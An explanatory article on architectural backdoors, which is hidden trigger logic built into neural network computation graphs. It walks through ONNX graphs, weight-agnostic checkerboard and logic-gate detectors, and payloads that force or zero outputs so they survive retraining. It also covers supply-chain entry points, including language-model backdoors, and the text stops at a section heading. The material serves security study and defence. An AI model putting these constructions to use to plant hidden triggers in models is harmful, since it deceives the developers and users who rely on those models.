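# Architectural backdoors hidden in the computation graphs of neural networks

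## What is an architectural backdoor, and where in a model does it sit?

An architectural backdoor is malicious behaviour that an attacker builds into the structure of a neural network, meaning its layers, its operators and the connections between them. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, the added structure changes the result. Most of the better-known backdoors sit in the weights a network learns during training. Developers can retrain or discard those weights, but they rarely discard the structure.

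Developers often get a model's structure from third parties. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) lists what they take from others instead of training a large model themselves: learned weights, encoders, tokenizers (which cut text into units), architecture definitions and exported computation graphs. The last two determine which operations the model performs.

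### Weights and architecture

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write it as F_Θ, a function that takes N numbers (the pixels of an image, say) and returns M numbers (one score for each class). Each layer computes

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i),

which means that it multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights w, adds a row of biases b and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. Training finds the values of w and b, and "weights" usually covers both. The designer chooses the number of layers, their sizes and φ.

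A computation graph is the same thing written out as a list of operations, called operators, and the connections that carry data between them. The graph below has five operators. It takes two numbers and returns a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), and W₂ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1).

| Step | Operator | Inputs | Result for x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
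| 1 | Matrix multiplication | x and W₁ | (3, −1) |
| 2 | Addition | step 1 and b₁ = (−1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | ReLU (negative numbers become 0) | step 2 | (2, 0) |
| 4 | Matrix multiplication | step 3 and W₂ | (2, 1) |
| 5 | Addition | step 4 and b₂ = (0, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) |

Cat has the higher score, 2 to 1.5. The twelve numbers in W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are the weights. The rest is the architecture, which consists of the five operators, their order, and which results each one takes as input. Retraining this network from scratch would replace all twelve weights but leave the architecture unchanged.

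A single file can hold both a model's architecture and its weights. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for moving models between software frameworks. Its specification defines a graph as a list of nodes, each a call to an operator, together with a list of parameters, which are named constants called initializers. The nodes may not form a cycle, so data runs through the graph once from input to output. Initializers hold learned weights, but they can also hold constants that someone typed in by hand, so the line between weights and architecture is less clear in a file than in theory.

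### Trigger, detector and payload

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, define a backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality that an attacker can activate with a special trigger, and a trigger as a modification to the original input. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign or an odd word in a prompt. An architectural backdoor has two parts. The trigger detector computes whether the trigger is present, and the payload changes what the model does if the detector finds it.

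Backdoors in a network's weights came before architectural ones, and BadNets is the standard example. Gu and colleagues added a small picture (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to copies of US traffic-sign images, relabelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained an ordinary detection network on the marked and unmarked images together. For each of the three pictures, the trained network classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. The network's architecture was standard, and the backdoor was in the weights as a result of training.

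*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless backdoor of this kind, which the language model Gaperon-8B acquired during pre-training. A trigger of nine Latin tokens switches the model's output from English to French.

Gu and colleagues also described a design in which the attacker leaves the clean network unchanged, adds a second network beside it to recognise the trigger, and merges the two outputs in a final layer. They considered this ideal but ruled it out because, in their scenario, the user specifies the architecture and the outside trainer returns only the weights. An attacker who also supplies the architecture could use this design, which roughly describes an architectural backdoor.

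*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) presented something very close to an architectural backdoor. It added a bypass from the input of a finished model to its output, with a trigger detector and a module that substitutes the attacker's answer. The detector is itself a small trained network, so resetting every weight in the modified model would erase it. This mattered little for the attack's targets, which were models already deployed in phone apps, where the parameters are frozen. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gave this class of attack its name and presented a design whose detector has no learned weights. Such a detector is weight-agnostic, meaning that it computes the same function whatever values the model's learned weights take, so it would survive a reset.

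The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts backdoors by whether the attacker tampers with the training data, the weights or the architecture. Poisoned data can affect the finished model only through its trained weights, so the first two methods both produce weight-level backdoors.

### How a graph can behave conditionally

A backdoor needs the equivalent of an "if" statement, and there are two ways to get one into a graph.

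One way to switch a backdoor on is with ONNX's If operator, which holds two smaller graphs and runs one or the other depending on a condition. ONNX's documentation describes such structures as usually slow and complex and advises developers to avoid them where possible. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) describes a backdoor for exported language models in which an If node switches the payload on. The drawback for an attacker is that an If node appears under its own name in the list of operators, so a reviewer who sees one in a simple image classifier has a reason to ask what it is for.

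The other way is plain arithmetic, and most of the published attacks use it. Let h stand for the values at some point inside the network, s for a fixed list of numbers of the same length, and T(x) for the detector's output, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The modified graph computes

h + T(x) · s

and passes the sum on in place of h. In the small network above, h after step 3 is (2, 0). Suppose the attacker picks s = (0, 5), and leave aside the slight change that the trigger itself makes to the input.

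- Without the trigger, h + 0·s = (2, 0) + (0, 0) = (2, 0). Steps 4 and 5 give (2, 1.5), and the answer is cat, exactly as before.
- With the trigger, h + 1·s = (2, 0) + (0, 5) = (2, 5). Steps 4 and 5 give (2, 6.5), and the answer is dog.

Apart from the detector, the attacker adds one multiplication and one addition. Both run on every input, but the amount added is zero when the trigger is absent.

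Briglia and colleagues use this formula in models that handle both images and text. Their trigger is a piece of text, and their s is a direction in the model's internal values that pushes its output towards a chosen concept. They store s as a bias among the model's weights, so even a recent architectural backdoor may be partly stored in the weights.

DeepPayload uses a close variant that chooses between two complete answers. The graph turns the detector's output into a mask m, equal to 1 or 0, and then computes a·m + b·(1 − m), where a is the attacker's answer and b is the model's own. If the model gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, and the attacker wants cat 0.01 and dog 0.99, the graph outputs the model's values when m is 0 and the attacker's when m is 1. Li and colleagues argue that neural networks have no equivalent of if/else, partly because training by gradient descent needs operators that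 are differentiable (smooth enough for the training procedure to compute how a small change in a weight would change the error). This is too strong as a claim about every format, because ONNX has an If operator. The arithmetic version has another advantage, which is that networks already use multiplications and additions everywhere.

The detector in the worked example has to return exactly 0 on clean inputs. If it returned 0.02, h would become (2, 0.1) each time, a small error that can disturb training or slightly reduce accuracy. Langford and colleagues call these small nonzero outputs "faint detections". The payload's effect also depends on any weights that come after it. Adding (0, 5) to h produces "dog" only because the second row of W₂ gives dog more weight, and a retrained W₂ might give cat more. DeepPayload avoids this dependence by placing its payload at the output, after the last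 of the original model's weights.

### Where hidden logic can enter

Langford and colleagues give the example of a system that reads number plates on a private road. A frequent user of the road wants it to report a wrong number whenever a sticker is next to the plate. He could try to arrange this at different stages of the model's life cycle.

A model begins as an architecture definition, which is code or a file that lists its operators and connections. Developers usually copy an existing definition. Copies differ for innocent reasons. Langford and colleagues point out that the version of ResNet18, a standard image network, in PyTorch's public hub differs from both the published design and a popular community version, and that users seldom check for such differences. An attacker can publish a version with a few extra operators. A bad definition could also come from automated architecture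 search, in which a program looks for a structure that performs well.

**Training.** The developer sets the weights, either by training from random starting values or by fine-tuning weights that someone else supplied. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) charts the known attacks at each stage of the process. Those on training include poisoned data, manipulation of the order of the training data, and a malicious loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). These attacks change the weights and need no extra operator.

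**Export.** The developer saves the finished model to a file for use elsewhere. An ONNX file contains both the weights and the "computation recipe", as Microsoft's *Graphs and IR* explains. The architecture is now in both the source code and the file, and an attacker who can edit the file can add operators that the source code does not contain.

A compiler translates the computation graph into code that runs quickly on a particular processor. Before generating that code, it typically produces a high-level intermediate representation that still looks like the graph, and sometimes a lower-level one that specifies memory allocation and parallel execution. A malicious compiler can insert a backdoor during this translation even if both the source code and the exported file are clean.

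To execute the model, a program called a runtime either interprets the graph step by step or runs a binary that the compiler produced ahead of time. An attacker with access to the device can still swap the model file or, as in an earlier attack that Clifford and colleagues cite, alter the running model's parameters.

Whether a later step removes the hidden logic depends on which parts of the model that step rebuilds and what it rebuilds them from. The table assumes that the hidden logic works regardless of the model's weights.

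| Where the logic entered | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch | New export from a clean definition | New compilation with a trusted compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | May weaken or remove it | Removes it | Leaves it, if the weights are the same | Leaves it |
| Architecture definition | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Exported file | Leaves it, if the developer works on the file's own graph | Leaves it, on the same condition | Removes it | Leaves it |
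| Compiler | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes it |

In the last row, the backdoor returns even if a developer discards all the model's weights, retrains on trusted data and exports again, because the same compiler adds the same logic to the clean model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors, including theirs, can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserted them.

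The architecture definition is the attractive choice for the man with the sticker if he expects the road's operator to retrain the model, but any of the first three options will work if he expects the operator to deploy a downloaded file unchanged.

### Ordinary malicious code is a separate problem

Architectural backdoors are easy to confuse with an older danger in model files. Some formats for saved models can contain code that runs when a user loads the file. That code can do anything an ordinary program can, such as read documents, open a network connection, or install software.

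An attacker who works only within a graph of standard operators can make the model's output wrong, but cannot make the graph delete a file. ONNX's specification describes a graph as a "side-effect-free computation", and a model for inference (for use, as opposed to training) as a stateless function that returns the same output for the same input, except when it uses random-number operators. Clifford and colleagues make the same distinction when they set apart an earlier attack on a machine-learning runtime, which was meant to cause side effects on the host computer, such as creating a file.

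Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful victim, who scans saved models for malicious code, checks the model's definition for obvious "if" statements about particular inputs, and runs the model in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine. Their attacker may use only ordinary, supported operators, so the scanner finds no malicious code. The sandbox lets through any output, including a wrong number plate, because the model is meant to produce outputs.

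ONNX lets developers define custom operators outside its standard list, and a runtime must reject any model that uses an operator set it doesn't support. A custom operator is implemented in ordinary software that someone has to install alongside the runtime, so the promise that a graph has no side effects holds only if that software has none.

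## How can a backdoor survive retraining from scratch?

A weight-agnostic trigger detector still works after retraining from scratch, but the backdoor may not survive, because the rest of the network may learn to cancel whatever the backdoor adds. Whether this happens depends largely on how often the detector fires during training.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this, in a June 2022 preprint, and published a revised version in 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They call their design a Model Architecture Backdoor, or MAB.

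### What the victim does with the model

In their scenario a user receives a complete model from an attacker, architecture and weights together. Bober-Irizar and colleagues test three things the user might do next:

- Direct use: the user checks that the model performs well on their own data and deploys it unchanged.
- Fine-tuning: the user starts from the supplied weights and trains further on a new dataset. Popular libraries such as Keras do this by default.
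- Retraining from scratch: the user keeps only the architecture and trains it on a new dataset.

The attacker works only through the network's definition, using ordinary components. Once the user has the model, the attacker can't control the value of any weight or which parameters training updates. This rules out the simple approach of building a detector from ordinary weights and relying on the user to keep them frozen.

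### An extra connection from the image

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain the design using AlexNet, an image classifier that they adapted to 32 by 32 pixel images. Its convolutional layers slide small learned filters over the image and record how strongly each filter matches at each place. An adaptive average pooling layer then averages neighbouring values to shrink the results to a 6 by 6 grid. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the grid into a score for each class.

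The attack replaces the pooling layer with a malicious version that also receives the original image, through an extra connection that bypasses the convolutional layers. The new layer pools the convolutional results as before, runs the trigger detector on the image, and adds the two outputs together. This is the same h + T(x) · s pattern, but it needs no separate s because the detector returns a number that is small for most images and in the thousands when the trigger is present. A number that large outweighs the rest of the grid, so the fully connected layers give a wrong answer.

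The detector needs the original image because the attacker doesn't know what the user's weights will be. A white pixel in the image has the same value whatever the weights are. After a few convolutional layers, the meaning of each number depends on which filter produced it, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that filters swap places even between two training runs on the same dataset. A detector that read those intermediate values would therefore not find the pattern it was built to detect after retraining.

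### How the detector recognises a checkerboard

Bober-Irizar and colleagues' first detector was designed to detect a 3 by 3 block of white pixels. It applied a steep exponential function to every pixel, which gave large values for white pixels and almost nothing for others. It then took the minimum over each 3 by 3 region, which is large only if all nine pixels are white. Ordinary photographs also contain white patches, and the researchers call this version NaiveMAB because stray patterns set it off so easily.

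The improved version looks for white and black pixels in the same small region, as in a checkerboard. Its formula is

A = avgpool(e^(β·img) − δ)^α × avgpool(e^(−β·img) − δ)^α,

where img is the image with pixel values from −1 (black) to +1 (white), avgpool takes the average over a 3 by 3 region, and β, δ and α are constants that the attacker writes into the architecture. Training doesn't touch them. The left-hand factor responds to white pixels. The right-hand factor has a minus sign in front of the image and so responds to black ones. Multiplying the two gives a large result only if the region contains both.

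The paper gives β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10 for the white-block detector, and this example uses the same values in the checkerboard formula. In the left-hand factor, a white pixel gives (e − 1)^10, or about 224, and a black pixel gives (1/e − 1)^10, or about 0.01. In the right-hand factor, these values are swapped. The table applies the formula to single 3 by 3 patches in one colour channel.

| Patch | Left-hand average | Right-hand average | A |
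|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (five white, four black) | 124.6 | 99.7 | about 12,400 |
| All white | 224.4 | 0.01 | about 2.3 |
| All mid-grey (pixel value 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight edge (six white, three black) | 149.6 | 74.8 | about 11,200 |

These figures assume that the power α applies to each pixel before the averaging, though the printed formula leaves the order unclear. If the averaging comes first, the positive and negative values in a checkerboard partly cancel, so A is about 0.000003 for the checkerboard but still 2.3 for a white patch. The detector would then respond far more strongly to plain white areas than to its own trigger. The white-block detector raises each pixel to the power before pooling, so the same order is very probably intended here.

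The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. Because an average doesn't depend on where the pixels are, the formula measures whether black and white occur together in a region, not whether they alternate. A sharp edge between pure black and pure white therefore scores almost as high as the checkerboard. Most edges in photographs are softer, and the tenth power greatly lowers the score for anything short of pure black or white. A light grey pixel of value 0.5, for example, gives about 0.01 in the left-hand factor, compared with 224 for white. Even so, printed text or a hard shadow could plausibly activate the detector.

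The detector also relies on the scale of the pixel values, which the user controls. Many developers scale pixels from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to +1. Black is then 0, the right-hand factor no longer responds to it, and the same checkerboard gives an A of about 0.7, less than a white patch. So a detector that works for any weights may still fail if the images are prepared differently. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists coping with various kinds of preprocessing among the requirements for its own attack, which uses the same kind of connection into a pooling layer. The attack adds this connection to models that are already trained, and its trigger changes each pixel by at most one step out of 255, which the eye can't see.

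Once it has a value of A for each region, the malicious layer keeps the largest value in each part of the image and adds the result to the pooled convolutional values. Taking the largest value instead of the average prevents the rest of the image from diluting the effect of a small trigger in one corner.

### What the experiments found

For the main tests, Bober-Irizar and colleagues used VGG-11, another standard image network, and put a 3 by 3 checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image. They compared their design with two weight-level backdoors. BadNets poisons the training data, while the method in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) edits the weights of a finished network directly.

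The results for direct use come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Task accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and triggered accuracy is the same share after the attacker adds the trigger to every image. The attacker wants high task accuracy and low triggered accuracy.

| Attack | Task accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
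| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | 1.05 |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | 8.06 |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | 3.93 |
| Architectural (MAB) | 80.2% | 10.0% | 8.02 |

These results are best cases, because the researchers trained 50 models with each attack and kept the one with the highest ratio among those with at least 75% task accuracy. They chose this method because an attacker could do the same before publishing a model. The unattacked network also loses a few points of accuracy when the trigger is present, presumably because the checkerboard covers part of the picture.

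When a user deploys the model unchanged, the architectural backdoor works no better than BadNets and reduces accuracy slightly more, by 1.2 percentage points relative to the clean network, compared with 0.2 for BadNets. Langford and colleagues attribute the loss to faint detections, such as the 2.3 for a white patch, because the network has to learn with this "average leakage" in its inputs. They add that the attacker must insert the original design before training, since a network trained without the leakage loses accuracy when it appears. Their own later design, with a detector that returns exactly zero on clean images, reached 81.4% task accuracy and 10.0% triggered accuracy in the same test.

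In the fine-tuning test, the attacker publishes a classifier for German traffic signs, trained on 19,829 images, and the user adapts it to Belgian signs with 3,158 images. The architectural backdoor survived fine-tuning, while the BadNets backdoor gradually faded and the handcrafted one disappeared after a single epoch (one pass through the training data).

The handcrafted backdoor was lost quickly here, but Hong and colleagues found theirs much harder to remove in a different test. They used fine-pruning, a defence that removes filters which stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes what is left. Even after the defence had reduced the model's accuracy by 5%, the handcrafted backdoors still succeeded on 81% to 96% of triggered images. Their method deliberately avoids the inactive filters that fine-pruning removes. A weight-level backdoor can therefore survive some kinds of further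 training, but the result on Belgian signs shows that its designer can't rely on this.

Retraining from scratch is a harsher test. The attacker used each of the three methods to backdoor networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the researchers confirmed that every backdoor worked before the handover. The user then reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognise twelve celebrities in IMDB-Wiki, a set of face photographs. After this, the networks that had carried BadNets or handcrafted backdoors reacted to the trigger no more than a network that had never had a backdoor.

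The architectural backdoor still worked after retraining. With the checkerboard in the corner, the retrained network's accuracy fell to the level of chance. In the paper's examples, it labelled photographs of Leighton Meester, Jim Parsons, Jon Hamm and Reese Witherspoon as Will Smith, all with 100% confidence. The attack also made the network less confident on clean images. Without the trigger, it identified Parsons with 37% confidence, compared with 91% for an unattacked network. The researchers trained each model 50 times to measure how much the results varied, and a statistical test confirmed that the architectural backdoor had survived and the others had not. They give the fall in accuracy on faces as eightfold in one place and tenfold in another. The backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs.

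The Will Smith example also helps explain what "chance" means in these results. The detector's output is so large that the layers after it receive nearly the same input for every triggered image, so the network gives nearly all of them the same label rather than guessing at random. On a test set with ten equally common classes, using one label for everything is right 10% of the time, which matches the figure in the table. During fine-tuning on traffic signs, accuracy on triggered images occasionally jumped because the backdoor had switched to a different constant label.

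The original design had a practical problem when a user deployed the retrained model. Langford and colleagues report that it relied on operations that ONNX does not support, and they assume the victim exports the trained model to a format of that kind. Exporting the design may still be possible, since they illustrate it with a picture of an ONNX model.

### When training removes a backdoor and when it cannot

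Bober-Irizar and colleagues conclude from their results that an architectural backdoor has three requirements. It needs a path from the input to the output that learnable weights cannot cancel. It also needs a weight-agnostic detector, which can be built from exponential functions, as theirs is, or from logic gates, as the next section describes. Finally, if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, the backdoor needs a part that treats the classes differently.

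The requirement about the path comes from how gradient descent works. Gradient descent uses each weight's gradient (how much the error would change if the weight rose slightly) to move the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It adjusts weights based only on errors on the training examples and doesn't check for backdoors.

Suppose first that the detector returns exactly 0 on every training image. The malicious layer then adds nothing, so the network's outputs, errors and gradients are the same as without the backdoor. Training therefore takes the same steps and does nothing to counter the backdoor. Langford and colleagues checked this by training networks with and without their backdoors from the same random seed, with all other sources of randomness switched off. The finished weights were identical bit for bit.

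A detector that fires by accident during training gives gradient descent something to work on. The small cat-and-dog network from the previous section shows how. For a picture of a cat, the values after step 3 were (2, 0). The payload added (0, 5), and the network's scores became 2 for cat and 6.5 for dog. Now suppose that this happens during training, on an ordinary picture with the label "cat":

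1. The usual training procedure for classifiers turns the scores into probabilities, here about 1% for cat and 99% for dog. The error is large.
2. The gradient for each weight in W₂ is the value that the weight multiplies, times the error in the score that it feeds. The payload has raised the second value to 5, so the weights in the second row of W₂ get large gradients, about −4.95 for cat and +4.95 for dog.
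3. With a step size of 0.1, the second row moves from (0, 1) to about (0.49, 0.51). The payload now adds about 2.5 to both scores, and so it no longer favours dog.

After the same update to the other weights in the last layer, the triggered input scores 4.97 for cat and 3.53 for dog. One accidental firing has disabled the backdoor. It has also made the second value, which used to be good evidence for "dog", almost useless as evidence for either animal. A real network has far more weights and won't change so neatly in a single step, but training pushes the weights the same way each time the detector fires on a correctly labelled image.

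Training can also cancel a backdoor without giving up a useful value. The convolutional layers receive the same image as the detector, so they may learn a function equal to the backdoor's contribution and subtract it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues observed this in some of their constructions. In their experiments with automated architecture search, small triggers were the most likely to occur by accident.

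In the preprint they concluded that an attacker needs a direct path from input to output, with no learnable parameters that could negate the trigger. Their own design lacks such a path, because the user trains the fully connected layers that follow the malicious pooling layer. The CVPR version more accurately describes the direct path as ideal and allows a looser arrangement, like theirs, as long as the trigger rarely occurs by accident in the training data. MAB's survival is therefore a matter of probability. A user whose training images happened to contain many hard black-and-white patterns might remove the backdoor without knowing it.

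Langford and colleagues describe a construction whose survival they can prove. They multiply the network's output by a switch:

f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x)),

where f(x) is the ordinary output and d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With the trigger, the result is a row of zeros whatever f computes, so no set of weights can restore the right answer. Nor can training make any progress towards one. The effect of every weight on the output also gets multiplied by 1 − d(x), which is zero, and the gradient vanishes. Even a developer who found the trigger and trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples of it would not change the result. This works because the multiplication is the last step. In MAB, by contrast, the backdoor adds a number in the middle of the network, and weights elsewhere can offset an addition.

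Vanishing gradients can also protect a weight-level backdoor, but only if the developer keeps the supplied weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a detector that checks the input for a digital signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without a secret key, so in practice the developer's data will never contain one. The detector's output is negative on all of that data, and if a ReLU follows, it turns that output into 0. Small changes to the weights inside the detector then don't change the model's output, so fine-tuning doesn't change those weights.

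A more general proof shows that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent cannot change. The converted network runs three copies of the original side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight can affect only one copy, so the other two still agree and the output stays the same. Every weight's gradient is therefore zero, whatever measure of error the developer uses. Neither result helps the attacker if the developer starts again from random values, because the copies would no longer agree and the signature check would be gone. A developer would also probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect on the network.

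### Choosing the wrong answer

MAB in its basic form is untargeted, so the attacker can make the model wrong but can't choose the wrong answer. Before training, nothing in a standard classifier distinguishes one class from another. Each output has the same connections to the layer before it, and only the learned weights make one output mean "frog" and another "truck". The user's training sets those weights, so the attacker can't know which class the model will favour when the backdoor adds a large number in the middle of the network.

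In the preprint, Bober-Irizar and colleagues wrote that their backdoor was "impossible to use for targeted attacks", and that a targeted version would need either several triggers or an architecture in which the classes have different connections. By the time of the CVPR paper, they had built a targeted version by changing the final layer of VGG-11 so that the detector's signal went to only one output, chosen by the attacker. After the network was retrained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it assigned every triggered image to the chosen class, whichever class they picked.

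They still preferred the untargeted version for the rest of their work, because a reviewer can easily spot an output layer that treats one class differently. To target a particular class, the attacker also needs to know how the user will order the classes, because the architecture can only single out a position in the list of outputs, say the fourth. This is no obstacle if the user retrains on a standard dataset with a fixed order of classes. If the user has a private list of employees' faces, the attacker can make the model always answer with the fourth person on the list but may not know who that is.

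## How can a network be made to recognise any chosen trigger without learned weights?

An attacker can make a network recognise almost any fixed pattern by building a logic circuit out of operators that networks already use. The circuit has no learned weights, so retraining does not change what it detects. The checkerboard detector from the previous section uses a formula that works for only one kind of pattern.

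Bober-Irizar and colleagues had already suggested a more general method, chaining bounded functions into logic gates and building "arbitrary detection logic" from them. Langford and colleagues developed this idea in a February 2024 preprint, which was published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on the original checkerboard attack.

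### A logic gate made of ordinary arithmetic

A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. The NAND gate ("not and") returns 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. Langford and colleagues build it from addition, subtraction and the sign function, which turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1, and leaves 0 as it is:

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

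| a | b | (1 − a) + (1 − b) | NAND(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other familiar gates can be built from NAND. NOT a is 1 − a, which equals NAND(a, a). a AND b is NOT NAND(a, b), and a OR b is NAND(NOT a, NOT b).

These gates can compute the answer to any yes-or-no question about a fixed number of bits. A table can list every possible input with its desired answer. For each row with the answer 1, the circuit applies NOT to the bits that are 0, then joins all the row's bits with AND. Joining the results with OR gives 1 on exactly the chosen rows. Since NOT, AND and OR can all be built from NAND, a circuit of NAND gates can compute any such table. Logicians call this property functional completeness.

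A trigger with one exact pattern is the easiest case, because its table contains a single 1. For the pattern 1110, the detector is

a AND b AND c AND (NOT d),

which returns 1 for that input and 0 for the other fifteen. A 3 by 3 patch of black and white pixels needs eight ANDs, plus a NOT for each black pixel. If the patch may appear anywhere in a 32 by 32 image, there are 900 places to check. This hardly enlarges the graph, because its operators work on whole arrays of numbers. The same few gates can process all 900 places at once, and taking the maximum of the results does the job of OR.

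Functional completeness guarantees that a circuit exists, but not that it is small or that anyone can find it. Whether an image contains a dog is a yes-or-no function of the image's bits, so some NAND circuit computes it, but nobody knows how to write one down without training a network first. In practice, then, an attacker can build a detector from gates for any trigger pattern, as long as they can specify it exactly.

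The gates also work reliably only when their inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and pixel values often aren't. Many developers standardise images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the typical spread, which puts some values below 0 or above 1. If a is 3 and b is 0, the sum inside the NAND gate is −2 + 1 = −1, its sign is −1, and the AND gate returns 1 − (−1) = 2, so it fires even though b is 0. If both inputs are 0.9, the AND gate returns 0, so slightly dim white pixels don't count as white.

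An attacker can avoid both errors by first using the sign function and ReLU together to convert each pixel to 1 or 0, depending on whether it passes a threshold. The threshold also lets the trigger vary a little in brightness. But the right threshold depends on how the developer scales the pixels, so a detector made of gates can still fail under unexpected preprocessing, as the checkerboard formula can.

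### Forcing one class to win

Once the gates have detected the trigger, the payload has to change the answer without knowing anything about the weights. Langford and colleagues demonstrate this on a small classifier with two trainable layers. The gates read four input values directly, before the first layer, and return v, which is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is not. After the last trainable layer, the graph has one score for each class, and the override takes two steps:

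1. Subtract the largest score from every score.
2. Subtract v × (smallest score − 1) from the score of class 0.

In a network with three classes, numbered from 0, and scores of (1, 4, 2), class 1 has the highest score. The first step changes the scores to (−3, 0, −2). The probabilities stay the same because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Class 1 still has a probability of 84%.

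Without the trigger, v is 0 and the second step does nothing. With the trigger, the smallest score is −3, so the graph subtracts −4 from the score of class 0, which rises from −3 to 1. The scores are now (1, 0, −2), so the network predicts class 0 with a probability of 71%, up from 4%.

The same thing happens for any starting scores. After the first step, no score is above 0. The second step replaces the score of class 0 with that score minus the smallest score, plus 1. The result is at least 1 because no score can be lower than the smallest, so class 0 beats every other class by at least 1, whatever the weights are.

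This holds even if the developer finds the trigger and trains on marked images with the correct labels. Gradients reach the weights in this design, so training will reduce class 0's lead. At best, though, the correct class scores 0 against 1 for class 0, with every other class far below. These scores give probabilities of about 27% and 73%, and the network still predicts class 0. The guarantee covers only the weights before the override, so a trainable layer placed after it could undo it. One of the defences that Langford and colleagues propose adds such a layer.

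In the example in Langford and colleagues' preprint, the caption and the code do not match. The caption gives the trigger as 1110 in the first four input values, but the code combines one value with the negations of the next three, so it responds to 1000. The code also reads the second to fifth values, because Python counts from 0. The argument works equally well for either pattern.

### The survival argument and its conditions

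The previous section described a second payload, in which Langford and colleagues multiply the model's whole output by a switch:

f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d*(x)),

where d*(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With the trigger, every score is zero and no gradient reaches the weights.

Accidental firing therefore can't help training cancel the backdoor the way it could in the checkerboard attack. If an ordinary training image happens to contain the trigger, this network can't learn anything from it and can't classify it properly later. The network loses some accuracy on clean images, but the backdoor remains.

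All of this depends on d* being exactly 1 or 0. Langford and colleagues offer a way to produce such a switch from a rougher detector d, provided that d returns the same value v for every triggered input:

d*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α × (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α.

They describe the result as an almost perfect detector if α is large enough and d seldom takes the value v on other inputs. At most one of the two ReLU terms can be positive at a time, so the formula simplifies to d* = (1 − u)^α, where u is the distance between d(x) and v. The table uses α = 10.

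| Distance u from the target value | d* | Factor applied to the scores, 1 − d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,024 | −1,023 |

The formula works as a switch only while the raw detector stays within 2 of its target value. At a distance of 2, a clean input has the same effect as a triggered one. At 3, the graph multiplies every score by −1,023, which reverses their order, so the least likely class wins. A larger α makes this worse. The preprint's two conditions don't rule this out, so the survival argument also requires d to stay well inside that range on clean inputs.

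A detector made of logic gates meets this condition automatically. It returns 1 for the trigger and 0 for everything else, so u is always 0 or 1 and d* is exact.

The checkerboard formula does not, because in the previous section's example it gave about 12,400 for a checkerboard and about 2.3 for a plain white patch, a distance of more than 12,000. The attacker would have to rescale the detector first, and Langford and colleagues suggest normalising a rough detector before raising it to a power. Dividing by 12,400 moves the target to 1 and the white patch to almost 0, as required. But the straight black-and-white edge, which scored 11,200, moves to about 0.90 and still gives d* = 0.36 with α = 10. Raising α to 100 reduces this to about 0.00004.

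A high α requires the trigger to match more precisely, and even at α = 10 a near miss doesn't help the attacker. At a distance of 0.01, the graph multiplies every score by 0.10, so the scores (1, 4, 2) become (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and class 1 still has the highest score. An attacker who edits an image file can supply the trigger exactly, but a camera will rarely record a sticker with exactly the same pixel values twice. For a physical trigger, the attacker would need thresholds that turn a range of brightness into exactly 1 or 0 before the detector applies this formula.

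### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

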